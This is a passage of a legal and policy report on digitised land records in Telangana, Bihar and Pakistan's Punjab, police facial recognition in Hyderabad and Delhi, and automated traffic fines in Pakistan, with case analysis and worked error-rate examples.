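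The 2020 Act had also removed much of the local system for resolving disputes. Under the previous law, from 1971, senior revenue officers acted in effect as local courts, hearing appeals against their juniors' decisions. The new Act provided no such appeal and sent pending ones to special tribunals, but Lakshman found that several had never reached them. Two months earlier, the High Court had held in *Reena Mathur v State of Telangana* that people could still appeal against orders that predated the Act. People with newer complaints often had to go to the High Court.

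Lakshman held that an order without reasons is a nullity, which gives anyone who was told only "rejected" a good ground for a writ petition. His remedy for the other problems was weaker. He gave the chief secretary and the land commissioner four weeks to address them and file a report, and told the commissioner to ask village officials what difficulties people faced. The case was due back in court on 15 June 2023. It is unclear what the officials reported or whether they fixed the portal's missing functions.

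### What replaced Dharani

Telangana elected a new government in late 2023. Its Bhu Bharati Act, which repealed the 2020 law, came into force on 14 April 2025, according to South First's *Bhu Bharathi, replacing Dharani, comes into effect in Telangana* (2025). Anyone affected by an entry can now apply to have it corrected, and a person in lawful possession can ask for a missing entry to be added. Before changing the record after an inheritance, the tahsildar must notify everyone whose interests the change would affect and consider their objections.

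The Act also restored local appeals. A landowner has 60 days to appeal against most orders to a more senior officer in the district, and usually 30 days for a second appeal. The government may provide free legal help. Deccan Chronicle reported that district collectors can remove land from the prohibited list. The News Minute's *How is Bhu Bharati, Telangana’s new land records system, different from Dharani?* reports that the government issued detailed rules on the day the Act took effect, while the previous government had issued no clear rules under the 2020 law.

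If the tahsildar makes no order on an inheritance application within the time limit, the record legally counts as amended. This protects heirs from an official who ignores them or waits for a bribe. But it could also remove someone's only safeguard, for example if three brothers apply without mentioning their sister and the tahsildar never sends out the notices.

The Act also excludes land belonging to the government. An official might argue that the correction procedure therefore doesn't cover a plot recorded as government land. The owner would answer that the exclusion depends on who owns the land, not on how it is recorded.

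The Act makes the government the default owner of inam land, which rulers once granted as gifts, with an exception for people who hold an occupancy rights certificate. Bhutharaju Jangaih, a farmer whose family had worked the same land for over a century, received a certificate in 2020, but Menon (2025), in *Setting the Land Record Straight*, presents him as one of the people Dharani had failed.

The election probably did more than the litigation to cause this change. Telangana's revenue minister said the government had kept its promise by replacing Dharani, according to Telugu360. Only the legislature could repeal the 2020 Act and create a new set of appeals. Lakshman's list may have helped, since the new Act deals with several of the faults he described, including the missing entries and the lack of appeals, but the timing alone does not prove that its drafters relied on it. By contrast,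 the court ordered the removal of Aadhaar and caste details in 2020, while the government that had built Dharani was still in power.

The minister reported more than 5.2 crore (52 million) visits and 3.8 lakh (380,000) new passbooks in the new portal's first year. These figures do not show how many wrong entries officials corrected. The time limits on appeals will help only people who discover an error and can use the system. The Hans India's *Bhu Bharati Act 2025* reports concern about rural residents without digital access.

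### Bihar and the missing mutations

In October 2019 the state of Bihar changed its registration rules to let registrars refuse to register a sale or gift of land unless the seller proved that the land was in his name in the jamabandi, the revenue department's register of landholders. For most flats in towns, sellers needed a similar municipal record. The state wanted to prevent several people from selling the same plot, a common cause of violent disputes. Registrars could apply the rule without software, but it had the same effect as a block on a portal, because a gap in one office's records stopped a transaction in another.

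Samiullah and other petitioners challenged the change in the Patna High Court, which dismissed their case in February 2024. The court thought the petitioners contradicted themselves by saying that a jamabandi entry does not prove ownership while also complaining that asking for one forced the registrar to decide who owned the land. It added that an owner whose land the state had not surveyed could seek relief from the appropriate authority.

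On 7 November 2025 Justices P. S. Narasimha and Joymalya Bagchi of the Supreme Court allowed the appeal. They first examined section 69 of the Registration Act, under which the state had made the rule. That section lets the head of the registration department regulate such things as record keeping, fines, indexes and office holidays. The older grounds for refusing a deed all helped the registrar identify the land and the people signing, or check formal requirements such as payment of the fee. The new ground required evidence of the seller's right to the land, which nothing in the Act allowed the department to demand.

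This also answers the High Court's point about contradiction. A registrar who asks for a jamabandi entry does not have to decide who owns the land, but he still makes the sale depend on evidence of ownership. The department had no power to impose that condition. Seven months earlier, in *K. Gopi v Sub-Registrar*, the Supreme Court had struck down a similar Tamil Nadu rule.

The judges also found that many owners could not comply. Bihar claimed that it had digitised all its land records and that anyone could apply online for a mutation and receive it within 21 days. The petitioners' lawyer replied that 80 percent of the entries were in the names of the current owners' ancestors. Bihar had not carried out a statewide survey since 1950. The Court did not have to test the 80 percent figure, because the state had acknowledged in its 2011 survey law that officials had not kept the registers up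 to date. The Court held that requiring a mutation before registration was arbitrary and interfered with the right to hold and dispose of property.

The reasoning on property rights goes too far in places. The judges wrote that even a law that impedes the easy transfer of property would be illegal. Taken literally, that would threaten stamp duty and many ordinary checks against fraud. The finding about Section 69 is narrower and more secure, but it would not help someone challenging Telangana's system, because the legislature there has told registrars to rely on the electronic record. That challenger would have to use the second argument and show that the record was too incomplete to support the restriction.

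The Court quashed the 2019 change for everyone in Bihar, so registrars can no longer refuse deeds under it. An heir whose grandfather is still on the register can now have a deed registered, but the buyer still has to check whether other heirs own a share. The law firm King Stubb & Kasiva notes that civil courts still make the final decision on title.

### The Court's remarks on blockchain

The judges also asked whether India could move to conclusive title, and suggested that blockchain might help. A blockchain is a ledger shared by many computers. Each batch of entries contains a mathematical fingerprint of the previous batch, so altering an old entry breaks the links after it, and the other computers can detect the change. The Court thought such a ledger could combine maps, surveys and revenue records and prevent officials from secretly altering them.

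Moving land records to a blockchain would make it harder for a corrupt clerk to change a name, but it would not show whether the name was right in the first place. The judges had made the same point about ordinary digitisation, writing that if the paper record is wrong, the digital version "will simply perpetuate the flaw". Bihar's present registers list landholders who have died, and a blockchain copy would preserve those entries. The system would also need a way to record corrections, and someone with authority to make them.

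Conclusive title depends mainly on the survey and hearings that come before any technology. The judges called this a "colossal administrative and legal challenge". They asked the Law Commission, which advises the central government on legal reform, to consult widely and write a report, but they set no deadline and did not order any government to adopt blockchain.

### How mistakes entered Punjab's records

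Pakistan's Punjab province piloted computerised land records in Lahore district in 2001 and later extended them across the province. The Punjab Land Records Authority now runs the system through local service centres. Operators mostly copied handwritten registers that village revenue clerks, called patwaris, had kept for generations. They could misread a name or a fraction, and even an accurate copy would be wrong if the patwari had never carried a mutation into the main register.

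A typing error can affect a whole khewat, a holding whose owners have shares in the same land. Suppose four relatives own 80 kanals (10 acres) in shares of a half, a quarter, an eighth and an eighth. If an operator types a quarter for the last share, the total comes to 90 kanals. A simple check will detect that there is an error, but not which share is wrong. If officials block the khewat until somebody finds the error, none of the four relatives can sell.

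ARY News' *Get your land record corrected in Punjab* (2025) sets out the authority's correction procedure:

1. The owner takes her original identity card to a service centre, where staff photograph her, check her biometrics and give her a token.
2. An official examines the record to see whether the mistake arose during data entry or in the field staff's papers.
3. The centre registers the complaint. If the papers are at fault, the revenue staff have to prepare a formal correction called a fard badar, which officials verify before the record changes.

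An owner whose identity card NADRA has blocked could have difficulty starting the procedure to correct her land record, so an error in one database may prevent her from correcting an error in another. The procedure is much simpler when the paper register is right, because the official can check the digital record against it. When the paper register is wrong, he may have to decide between the competing claims of relatives or neighbours, and the courts limit his power to do that.

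### Faiz Ullah Khan and a century-old mutation

In January 2026, the Federal Constitutional Court of Pakistan ruled on who may correct a land record. The case, *Faiz Ullah Khan & others versus Member Board of Revenue Punjab, Lahore* (2026), concerned three mutations of land in Layyah district that revenue officers had approved in 1907 and 1913, after a civil court's decree, but that nobody had entered in the record of rights. The same law governs mistakes that operators made when they digitised the records, although no computer caused this omission.

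On 29 September 2020, the family applied to have the mutations implemented. A district revenue officer refused in December 2021. An additional commissioner allowed their appeal in April 2022, and four months later a member of the Board of Revenue, the province's highest revenue authority, reversed that decision. The family then filed a writ petition, which the Lahore High Court dismissed in October 2025.

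The family's lawyer relied on two sections of the Punjab Land Revenue Act 1967. Section 166 lets revenue officers correct mistakes in the record at any time, and Section 172 bars civil courts from matters concerning the correction of entries. He argued that the family would have no remedy if the revenue officers could not help either.

The FCC refused leave to appeal. It held that Section 166 covers clerical and arithmetical mistakes that nobody seriously disputes. Over more than a century, other people had probably bought or inherited parts of the same holding in reliance on the existing entries, and changing the record without hearing them would breach natural justice. The family also had not explained why their predecessors never acted. The FCC found that they had a remedy under Section 53, which allows a person harmed by an entry to challenge it by asking a civil court to declare her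 rights.

The judges contrasted this with *Dildar Ahmad v Member (Judicial-III), Board of Revenue* (2013). There, officials had mistakenly reduced one co-owner's land while reorganising scattered plots. The Supreme Court let revenue officers correct the error, although the matter was 17 years old, because the other co-owner could not justify his claim to the extra land.

The FCC also agreed with the Lahore High Court that a writ petition was the wrong way to resolve the dispute, because it required hearing witnesses and examining old records. After more than five years and five decisions, the family could at best start again in a civil court.

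Under these rulings, an operator who typed 18 kanals where the paper record shows 81 made a clerical mistake, which a revenue officer can correct. If someone has since bought land relying on the wrong figure, the buyer would lose something by the correction, and the dispute probably belongs in a civil court. An owner who finds the error early therefore has a much easier case, but the authorities do not necessarily tell owners what the operators typed.

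Section 53 and a similar provision in Telangana's 2025 Act protect only a person who is in possession of the right she claims. Someone who has already lost the land to a person with a false entry may have to sue for possession instead, which is harder.

### Whether digitisation reduced bribery and delay

Paper land records gave officials many opportunities to demand money, and computers seem to have removed some of them. The Indian state of Karnataka computerised its farm records in a project called Bhoomi, and in 2002 the Public Affairs Centre, a research group in Bengaluru, surveyed people who had used the records. Of those who used the new kiosks, 3 percent reported paying a bribe, compared with 66 percent under the manual system. This is strong evidence about getting a copy of one's record, but weaker evidence about correcting a false entry, which an official still has to investigate.

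Hayat (2015) reported that citizens in Punjab could get their land records in 30 minutes and have them attested in 50, at centres serving 143 sub-districts. Those times came from the government, not a survey. Business Recorder asserted that revenue officials were still taking bribes where computerisation was incomplete, but offered no measurements. The economist Sabrin Beg found better evidence of a benefit by comparing areas with and without the system as it was gradually introduced. Landowners in computerised areas were more likely to rent out their land and take work outside farming, which suggests they were less afraid of losing land they did not farm themselves.

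Software cannot speed up a change to a land record if the official who must approve it does not act. The News International reported that many Punjab cases had stalled because revenue officers and registrars did not decide them after people had given their statements and fingerprints. The authority changed the software to require a decision within three days. Such a deadline may reduce delay and opportunities for bribery, but an officer with too many files can meet it by approving or refusing them unread.

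Mistakes in the records have taken longer to correct. Butt (2026), in *Lahore admin moves to address land record discrepancies*, reports that in May 2026, a quarter-century after the first pilot, the Lahore administration gave its staff 30 days to resolve 20,759 problems with mutations. It also told them to deal with 6,377 missing mutations and 1,309 khewat cases. To meet the deadline, staff at the Raiwind centre would have had to resolve 233 mutation problems a day, including weekends.

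## Facial recognition by police in Hyderabad and Delhi

Unlike the software in land registries, police facial recognition depends on machine learning, and it can affect people who have never applied to the state for anything. Two petitioners have asked Indian courts to decide whether the police may use it without a law made for the purpose. S. Q. Masood, who also brought the case about Telangana's cancelled ration cards, filed the first petition after officers in Hyderabad photographed him in the street. A. A. Rahim, a member of the upper house of parliament, filed the second in July 2026 after Delhi Police scanned a student protest.

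### From a face to a match

A police search usually works like this:

1. A camera or an officer's tablet takes a picture, and software finds the faces in it.
2. A neural network, which has learned from a large collection of labelled photographs, turns each face into a list of numbers called a template. Two photographs of the same person should produce similar lists even if the lighting differs.
3. The software compares the new template with the templates in a police database and gives each pair a similarity score.
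4. If a score reaches a set threshold, the software reports a match.
5. An officer decides what to do about it.

A police search compares a face with every photograph in the database, while an Aadhaar check compares it with only one stored record. Each extra comparison is another chance of a false match.

Delhi Police treats a similarity score of 80 percent or more as a positive match, according to a 2022 reply to a right-to-information request. Rahim (2026) attached the reply to *Writ Petition Under Article 32 of the Constitution of India*. The software's maker chooses the scale, so a score of 80 percent doesn't mean there is an 80 percent chance that the two photographs show the same person. The same score may be strong evidence from one product and weak evidence from another. Finding out how often photographs of different people score that high requires testing the software on known faces.

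### A few wanted people in a large crowd

Suppose 10,000 people walk past a camera, and 20 of them are in the police database. The software recognises 18 of the 20. When it compares photographs of two different people, it wrongly matches them once in a million comparisons. If the database holds 100,000 photographs, the chance that a passer-by who is not in it matches at least one of them is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000, or about 9.5 percent. The table shows the result for databases of three sizes.

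| Photographs in the database | Innocent person's chance of a match | Innocent people flagged | Listed people flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 18 | 36% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 99 | 18 | 85% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 950 | 18 | 98% |

The share of wrong flags also depends on how many of the people scanned are in the database. If 2,000 of the 10,000 were in the largest database and the software recognised 1,800 of them, about 30 percent of the flags would be wrong. A police force that announces only its number of matches therefore reveals very little about the software's accuracy.

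An officer who compares the two pictures can discard some of the false matches. But the software selects people who look alike, and they are the hardest strangers to tell apart by eye.

### Masood's challenge in Hyderabad

Masood was going home from Chhata Bazar during the second wave of Covid-19 when two policemen told him to take off his mask. He asked why, since the police were fining people for not wearing one. They photographed him with a tablet, and he saw them photograph several others, according to South First's *How Hyderabad Police justified facial recognition surveillance* (2023). The Wire's *Telangana HC issues notice on PIL challenging use of facial recognition technology* dates the incident to May 2021. Bar and Bench gives May 2019, but the mask and the lockdown make 2021 much more likely.

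Masood sent the police a legal notice asking which law they had relied on, whether they had kept the picture and who could see it. They did not reply. He told Context (*In India's surveillance hotspot, facial recognition taken to court*) that, as a Muslim who works with minority groups, he feared a wrong match and the harassment that might follow.

In his public interest petition to the Telangana High Court, he argues that no law authorises the technology, that it is unnecessary and disproportionate, and that nothing prevents its misuse. *Telangana HC issues notice in challenge to FRT* summarises these four main claims. It is by the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group that helped to draft the petition. On proportionality, Bar and Bench reported his argument that the state must show that its use of the technology is targeted and narrow, and that it has reasonable cause each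 time. He also claimed under Article 14 that the software makes more mistakes with marginalised groups. He asked the court to prohibit facial recognition for any purpose and to suspend it while the case was pending.

On 3 January 2022 Chief Justice Satish Chandra Sharma and Justice Abhinand Kumar Shavili issued notice to the state and the police.

Masood cannot prove from the photograph alone that anyone ran his face through a database. The police told the court that the system automatically records each officer's use of it, so the judges could settle the question quickly by asking the police for the log of that day's searches.

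### The laws the police cited

Hyderabad's police commissioner, C. V. Anand, replied that the technology was lawful in an affidavit reviewed by MediaNama, a technology news site. He described it as a standalone tool that checks people behaving suspiciously against a national police database, the Crime and Criminal Tracking Network and Systems (CCTNS). He denied that the police used it covertly or to track the public. He also said it was separate from the city's cameras, although officers could run camera footage through it in particular investigations.

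Anand relied on several laws and rules, none of which clearly covers what happened to Masood:

| Authority | What it covers | Difficulty for the police |
|---|---|---|
| Section 149, Code of Criminal Procedure | The duty to prevent offences for which police can arrest without a warrant | It does not mention collecting biometric data |
| Identification of Prisoners Act 1920 | Photographs and measurements of convicted and certain arrested people | Masood was neither |
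| Criminal Procedure (Identification) Act 2022 | A wider replacement for the 1920 Act | Parliament had not passed it in May 2021 |
| Telangana Public Safety Act 2013 | Security cameras | Anand said facial recognition was separate from the cameras |
| Covid-19 rules | Street checks in 2021 | Making a man remove his mask does not enforce a mask rule |

The first of these, the general duty to prevent crime, is the broadest. If it satisfied the legality requirement, the police would need no further authority for any kind of surveillance. The night visits in *Kharak Singh* were also meant to prevent crime, but the Supreme Court still required a statute.

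Anand's remark that his officers were not "barging into anybody's house" raises a different argument, that people have no privacy in the street. The *Kharak Singh* majority thought that watching a person's movements infringed no right, but the nine-judge bench overruled that part of the decision in 2017. A match also gives an officer a stranger's name and police record, which a passer-by would not learn from seeing his face.

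Anand said in his affidavit that only authorised officers could use the system and that there were "adequate safeguards", but MediaNama noted that the affidavit did not explain most of them. A police official had said in 2021 that officers delete a picture that produces no match, but the person photographed cannot check this. Anand also contradicted his affidavit at a press conference on 21 December 2022, where, South First reported, he said that the Hyderabad police did not use facial recognition because it "amounts to human rights violation".

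The case was still pending in January 2023. No later hearing or judgment has come to light, nor has any order suspending the technology.

### From missing children to protesters in Delhi

Anand could cite only one court decision, *Sadhan Haldar v The State*. In that case, the Delhi High Court accepted that police could use facial recognition to look for missing children by comparing their photographs with those of children in care homes. This approval gave Delhi Police a reason to acquire the software, and Anand told the Telangana High Court that his force had adopted "the same technology" for the same purpose.

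In August 2018 Delhi Police told the High Court that the facial recognition software was 2 percent accurate. A year later the central government's child welfare ministry put its accuracy below 1 percent and said it could not distinguish boys from girls. Neither figure was clearly defined, but both seem to describe how rarely the software found a child. If so, they reflect missed matches, which are to be expected when children grow and the photographs are old. They do not show how often the same software would match an innocent adult with a suspect.

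The two uses also call for different thresholds. In a search for a lost child, officials can accept a long list of possible matches, because a parent can look at the pictures and a wrong match does little lasting harm. A search for an armed robber calls for a stricter threshold, because police may detain someone the software has wrongly matched before anybody looks closely.

Delhi Police nevertheless expanded its use of facial recognition beyond finding missing children. In March 2020 the home minister, Amit Shah, told parliament that the software had helped identify more than 1,100 people from footage of that year's riots in the city. In its 2022 reply to an information request, the force said it generally restricted facial recognition to finding missing persons, identifying dead bodies and investigating "heinous cases". By 2026 it was scanning a demonstration and had equipped officers with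 smart glasses. The News Minute's *Explained* notes that India still has no dedicated law on facial recognition. The High Court's approval in *Sadhan Haldar* cannot substitute for one because it concerned children whose families wanted the police to find them.

### Which neighbourhoods would be scanned most

The Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, a Delhi think tank, found that Muslim areas were over-represented among the more heavily policed parts of the city, and concluded that facial recognition would affect Muslims disproportionately. Ameen Jauhar and Jai Vipra of the centre describe the research in JURIST's *Addressing Constitutional Challenges in Use of Facial Recognition Technology*.

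People whom the police scan more often face a higher risk of a false match, even if the software is equally accurate for everyone. If two people each face a 1 percent risk of a false match per scan, and the police scan one of them ten times a year and the other once, their yearly risks are about 9.6 percent and 1 percent. Any difference in accuracy between groups would be an additional source of unequal risk.

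The study is a forecast based on where policing is concentrated. It did not count actual scans or wrong matches, and Delhi Police has not published those figures by neighbourhood. A court could cite the study as a reason to demand the figures, but would probably want to see them before finding a breach of Article 14.

### Rahim's petition

Around 20 June 2026, a group called the Cockroach Janta Party and several student organisations began a sit-in, with police permission, at Jantar Mantar, Delhi's main protest site. The protests concerned NEET, the medical entrance examination, and according to Rahim, more than 10,000 people attended at their peak.

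According to Rahim's petition, the police told reporters that they had installed four facial recognition units at the entrances and exits and linked them to their database. The petition says that they also processed live video in a vehicle called Ikshana and wore AjnaLens smart glasses, both from private companies. Some officers allegedly took protesters' fingerprints with an app called Abhigyan and compared them with a national fingerprint database, although they had not arrested anyone. Others allegedly filmed on their personal phones, and Rahim says that some threatened to send pictures to young protesters' parents and colleges. His allegations draw largely on press reports, and the Supreme Court has made no findings on them.

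His main argument is that no statute allows this surveillance. The standing orders under which Delhi Police manages protests do not mention facial recognition, and even if they did, an internal order would not satisfy the 2017 privacy judgment. He also argues that the surveillance discourages people from exercising their rights to speak and assemble under Article 19. On retention, he cites a senior officer's reported admission that the police were following no guidelines and might keep the footage indefinitely.

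Rahim is less convincing on necessity. He is right that barricades, bag checks and ordinary video could have kept order, but the police also wanted to identify people in the crowd with criminal records, which barricades cannot do. The better objection is to that aim itself, since a person with a criminal record has the same right to attend a peaceful protest as anyone else.

In *Malak Singh v State of Punjab and Haryana* (1981), the Supreme Court allowed discreet surveillance of habitual offenders within narrow limits. Rahim cites the case because the police had no recorded reason to suspect most of the people they scanned. The government could also rely on it by arguing that it was only looking for offenders. The remaining question is whether the police intrude on someone's privacy when software measures her face and finds no match. Rahim says they do, even if they hold the data only for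 a moment.

He asks the Court to forbid facial recognition at peaceful assemblies until parliament authorises it. Failing that, he wants the police to assess the risks to people's data before each use. He also asks for a procedure through which anyone who attended an assembly can find out whether the software matched them, see the match score and have the data deleted. This procedure would especially help people the software had misidentified, and the Court could order it without deciding whether the technology is constitutional.

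The Delhi High Court was also considering surveillance at the site. On 28 July, the day Rahim filed his case, it suggested that a petitioner before it study the police procedures and data protection law and then file a new plea, LiveLaw (2026) reported. On 13 August, Chief Justice Surya Kant and Justices Joymalya Bagchi and V. Mohana of the Supreme Court agreed to hear Rahim's petition and grouped it with earlier ones about the protests, according to The Pioneer's *SC to hear plea against Delhi Police's facial recognition use at protest* (2026). Hindustan Times' *SC to test legality of Delhi Police use of facial recognition* (2026) reported that they issued notice to the central government and the police commissioner.

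### What the government answered

Delhi Police replied within days. Bar and Bench's *Facial recognition tech used at CJP protests* reported the police's position that the system had looked only for people with criminal records and had identified 2,873 of them between 20 and 26 July. Brut's *How Delhi Police Identified 2,873 People Using Facial Recognition At CJP Protest* adds from the affidavit that 2,402 of the matches came from a database called Crime Kundli and 471 from police dossiers, and that 92 people had links to more than ten cases each. The police said that a match was only the first step, and that officers would then check in the field whether the person had been there. They also denied creating a profile of everyone present.

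At the hearing on 18 August, Solicitor General Tushar Mehta told the judges that the system "only captures hardened criminals", meaning people in national crime records who stood accused of serious offences. Rahim's lawyer, Menaka Guruswamy, replied that the police "collect all pictures", as LiveLaw's *Pleas Against Police Action During CJP Student Protests* (2026) recorded. Guruswamy is right about how the technology works, because the software has to measure every face to find which ones are in the database. The police say they do not keep a profile of everyone, which may also be true, but that claim concerns what happens after the scan.

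Mehta's description does not fit the affidavit very well either. According to Madhyamam's *Delhi Police tells SC facial recognition used only to catch ‘criminals’*, the police said their special team would examine only those of the 2,873 who had records involving serious offences. Some of the others presumably had minor records. An entry in a police database also does not mean a court has convicted the person.

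The affidavit omits the most important figure, which is how many of the 2,873 matches the field checks confirmed. The number of people the cameras scanned over the week and the number of photographs in the databases are also unknown, so nobody outside the police can estimate how many matches were false.

### How the list of matches affected prosecutions

The Supreme Court has protected some of the data without ruling on how the police obtained it. On 28 July it ordered the authorities to preserve protesters' personal information and digital data and not to publish them. Its order of 18 August, *Shailendra Mani Tripathi versus Union of India & Ors* (2026), set up a committee of three retired judges and two retired police chiefs to investigate the protests. The committee is also to assess how far any surveillance was consistent with the rights to privacy and free assembly, and it may consult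 technical experts. LiveLaw's *Supreme Court Forms 5-Member Committee Led By Ex-SC Judge Subhash Reddy* (2026) reported that the judges wanted the committee's first report to deal with excessive force and violence against women, which leaves surveillance for later.

A committee with experts could obtain the threshold, the error rate and the results of the field checks, which neither Masood nor Rahim has been able to get. But the judges could decide the main legal question, whether a law authorises the scanning, from the statutes without any of those facts. They have not told the police to stop in the meantime.

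On 1 September the Court used Article 142 to quash the police cases against protesters across India and barred new ones over incidents between 20 and 25 July. The one exception allows Delhi Police to pursue a single case against 2,873 people who were at Jantar Mantar and had serious criminal records, according to LiveLaw's *Supreme Court Quashes FIRs Across Country Over Student Protests; Bars Future FIRs*. Mehta had asked for permission to open a case about bodily harm and destruction of property, and said that only grave and heinous offences would count as a record, LiveLaw reported.

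The police said they had identified exactly this number of people by facial recognition, so the exception almost certainly refers to the same list. If so, a match now has a serious legal consequence. Of two students who stood side by side and did nothing wrong, one could be free of the case while the other remains under investigation because the software linked her to an old police file. If one match in twenty is false, about 144 people lost the Court's protection by mistake. If the police put every match on the list without checking it, each person's inclusion was an automated decision.

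The Court had some reason for the distinction. Its July order had already denied protection to people accused of grave offences, and the police still have to prove what each suspect did. Supreme Court Observer's *SC quashes Jantar Mantar protest FIRs across India* quotes the Chief Justice describing the order as a "healing balm" that preserved the state's right to prosecute. But an accusation from years ago is poor evidence that someone damaged property in July 2026. The Court could have limited the case to people who officers had confirmed were present or who appeared on video taking part in violence.

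On 10 September the Supreme Court refused to change the membership of the committee on the NEET protests, according to Telangana Today's *Supreme Court refuses to reconstitute NEET protests panel* (2026). No ruling on facial recognition was known by early December.

### Whether the 2022 identification law authorises scanning

The Criminal Procedure (Identification) Act 2022 is the closest thing the police have to a statute on facial recognition. It replaced the 1920 law and greatly widened the "measurements" that officers may take, which now include iris scans and behavioural traits as well as photographs and fingerprints. The National Crime Records Bureau stores these measurements and can share them with other law enforcement agencies.

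Anand argues that the Act gives the police enough power to use tools such as facial recognition to prevent crime and identify suspects. The best version of this argument is that if the police lawfully hold a convicted robber's photograph, they must be allowed to compare it with something, or there would be no point in keeping it. Officers have always looked for familiar faces in crowds, and on this view the software only does so faster.

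Rahim answers that the Act lists the people whose measurements the police may take: people who have been convicted or arrested, people a court has ordered to give security for good behaviour, and people in preventive detention. A magistrate can also order a person to give measurements for an investigation. A student who walks through an entrance at Jantar Mantar is in none of these groups, and no magistrate has made an order about her.

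Rahim's reading is closer to the Act's text. The Act may well authorise the photograph in the database, but each search also needs a new picture and template of a person in the street, and the Act authorises those only for the categories of people it lists. Parliament would hardly have listed the categories so carefully if the police could take anyone's measurements. The government's position would be stronger if officers photographed a man after arresting him, because he would then fall within one of the categories.

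The Act itself faces legal challenges. Biometric Update reported that the Supreme Court turned one away in 2024. The OECD's *Delhi High Court Reviews Legal Challenge to AI-Enabled Biometric Data Collection* (2026) reports that two university students brought another in the Delhi High Court, which asked the authorities to respond. Rahim's petition lists two challenges as pending in the Supreme Court. A judgment upholding the Act would not settle his case, because he says the Act does not cover the scanning.

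Parliament could also remove his main argument by passing a law that permits facial recognition at protests. Jauhar and Vipra pointed out in 2022 that the same is true of Masood's case. The courts would then have to decide whether the scanning was proportionate, and error rates and match thresholds, which they can ignore for now, would become central to that decision.

### Contesting a match in a criminal trial

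An accused person can challenge a match without asking a court to rule on the whole system, but the law on such evidence is not well developed. Jauhar and Vipra pointed out that the Indian Evidence Act's rules treated electronic records as substitutes for paper documents, and that it was unclear how much weight a court should give to an algorithm's output. The law that replaced the Act in 2024 kept a similar approach, requiring a party that produces an electronic record to supply a certificate about how a computer produced it. Such a certificate can help show that nobody altered a video, but not that the software identified a face in it correctly.

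To test the match, the defence would need the original picture, the similarity score, the threshold and the other people the software suggested. A score of 81 means much less if two strangers scored 80. The defence would also need to know how often that version of the software makes mistakes with pictures of similar quality.

Prosecutors may be able to avoid these questions by using the match only to find a suspect and then asking a witness to identify him. This can hide a false match, because the software selected the man for looking like the person in the video, and an honest witness might pick him out for the same reason.

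Someone wrongly included among the 2,873 may have simpler evidence that he was elsewhere that week, such as phone records or an employer's attendance register, but he can use it only if he knows he is on the list.

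## Police cameras, automated fines and phone surveillance in Pakistan

A driver in Pakistan whom a traffic camera wrongly identifies gets a fine and can challenge it in court, whereas someone whom Delhi's police software wrongly matches may never find out. Drivers, bus owners and political parties have challenged camera fines in Lahore and Karachi, mostly by disputing the legal authority for them. In Islamabad, a judge investigating leaked phone calls uncovered a much more secretive phone surveillance system.

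### What the cameras do and which laws cover them

Lahore and Islamabad have had police camera networks, called Safe City projects, since 2016. The Chinese company Huawei built both, with software that can read number plates and compare faces with stored photographs. In October 2025 the chief minister of Sindh province opened Karachi's Traffic Regulation and Citation System (TRACS). According to The News' *Karachi's new e-challan system nets over Rs12.5m in six hours*, TRACS started with 200 cameras and connects to the vehicle register, the driving licence database and a NADRA service. The province plans 12,000 cameras.

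The legal basis depends on what the police use the cameras for:

| Use | What the software does | Legal authority |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic fines in Punjab, including Lahore | Detects a violation and reads the plate | Disputed until 2025, when the province wrote camera fines into its motor vehicle law |
| Traffic fines in Karachi | The same | Sindh's version of the motor vehicle law and a 2025 notification, both under challenge |
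| Alerts about stolen or wanted vehicles | Compares a plate with a list | General police powers to prevent and investigate crime |
| Face matches | Compares a face with stored photographs | No specific statute has come to light |

Detecting a missing helmet or reading a dirty plate normally takes machine learning. Comparing the plate number with a list does not.

As of early December 2026, there were no known Pakistani rulings on facial recognition matches or on predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crime will happen or who will commit it. This doesn't mean that the police don't use these tools. A driver whom officers stop because of an alert may think they picked him at random, and so have no reason to sue over the software.

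### How a camera reading becomes a fine

An automated fine, which Pakistanis call an e-challan, usually involves these steps:

1. A camera films a vehicle, and software detects a violation such as speeding or crossing a red light.
2. Other software finds the number plate in the picture and converts it to text.
3. The system looks up that number in the province's vehicle register and finds the owner's name and address.
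4. It sends the owner a ticket, electronically or by post.
5. If the owner neither pays nor contests the ticket in time, the amount rises and the authorities may seize the vehicle.

If no officer examines the picture before the ticket goes out, the fine is an automated decision.

If the software misreads one character at the second step, the ticket goes to a stranger. Cloned plates are harder to detect because the software correctly reads a number that belongs to another car. That car's owner can disprove the charge if the picture shows a different model, but a careful criminal copies the plate of a car identical to their own. When Lahore's traffic police found a vehicle with 54 unpaid tickets in September 2026, their chief said a crackdown on fake and tampered plates would continue, according to The Express Tribune's *Vehicle with 54 unpaid e-challans found* (2026).

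After a vehicle is sold, a camera can read its number plate correctly and match it to the right car, but the register may still name the seller as the owner. According to Dawn, a petition by the religious party Jamaat-i-Islami alleges that many vehicles in Karachi are sold without a formal transfer because corruption in the registration office discourages people from applying.

Karachi's system had issued more than 600,000 tickets by mid-March 2026, or over 4,200 a day, according to ARY News' *Over 23,000 vehicles blacklisted under e-challan system in Karachi* (2026). The share that reached the wrong person is unknown, but 1 percent would be more than 6,000 tickets. The News' *Over 38,000 incorrect e-challans cancelled as AI system introduced* (2026) described a procedure in Punjab for reviewing wrong tickets. The 38,000 cancellations don't show the overall error rate, because many people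 will pay a small fine they don't owe rather than go to the trouble of contesting it.

### Falak Sher and the missing law in Punjab

Falak Sher runs a fleet of vehicles with hired drivers. He bought a bus in October 2021 and registered it in his name. In December he checked the website of the Punjab Safe Cities Authority, which runs the cameras, and found that he owed 750 rupees for an offence in November. Yasif (2022) reports in *LHC orders govt to rectify electronic-challan system* that Sher faced about 55 tickets, some from before he owned the bus. The Authority told him that the current owner had to pay or it would impound the bus.

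The government had trouble explaining which law allowed this. In an earlier case, its lawyer told the Lahore High Court that there was no law on e-challans and that they were collected on the basis of a court order, according to ProPakistani. By then the Authority had issued more than 4.4 million e-challans in two years. In Sher's case, Dawn reported, a government lawyer first argued that the Provincial Motor Vehicles Ordinance 1965 empowered the Authority to issue tickets. At a later hearing, he said the Authority was not issuing tickets and only assisted the traffic police.

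Justice Tariq Saleem Sheikh ruled for Sher in early June 2022. Section 116-A of the 1965 Ordinance allowed an authorised officer to fill in a form and hand copies to the offender at the roadside. The judge held that a ticket that reaches the owner later does not meet that requirement. He also found no power to issue such tickets in the Authority's 2016 statute. The court order that the government relied on had only suggested ways to manage traffic on one Lahore road. He wrote that the "e-ticketing system has no sanction of law", as quoted in Dawn.

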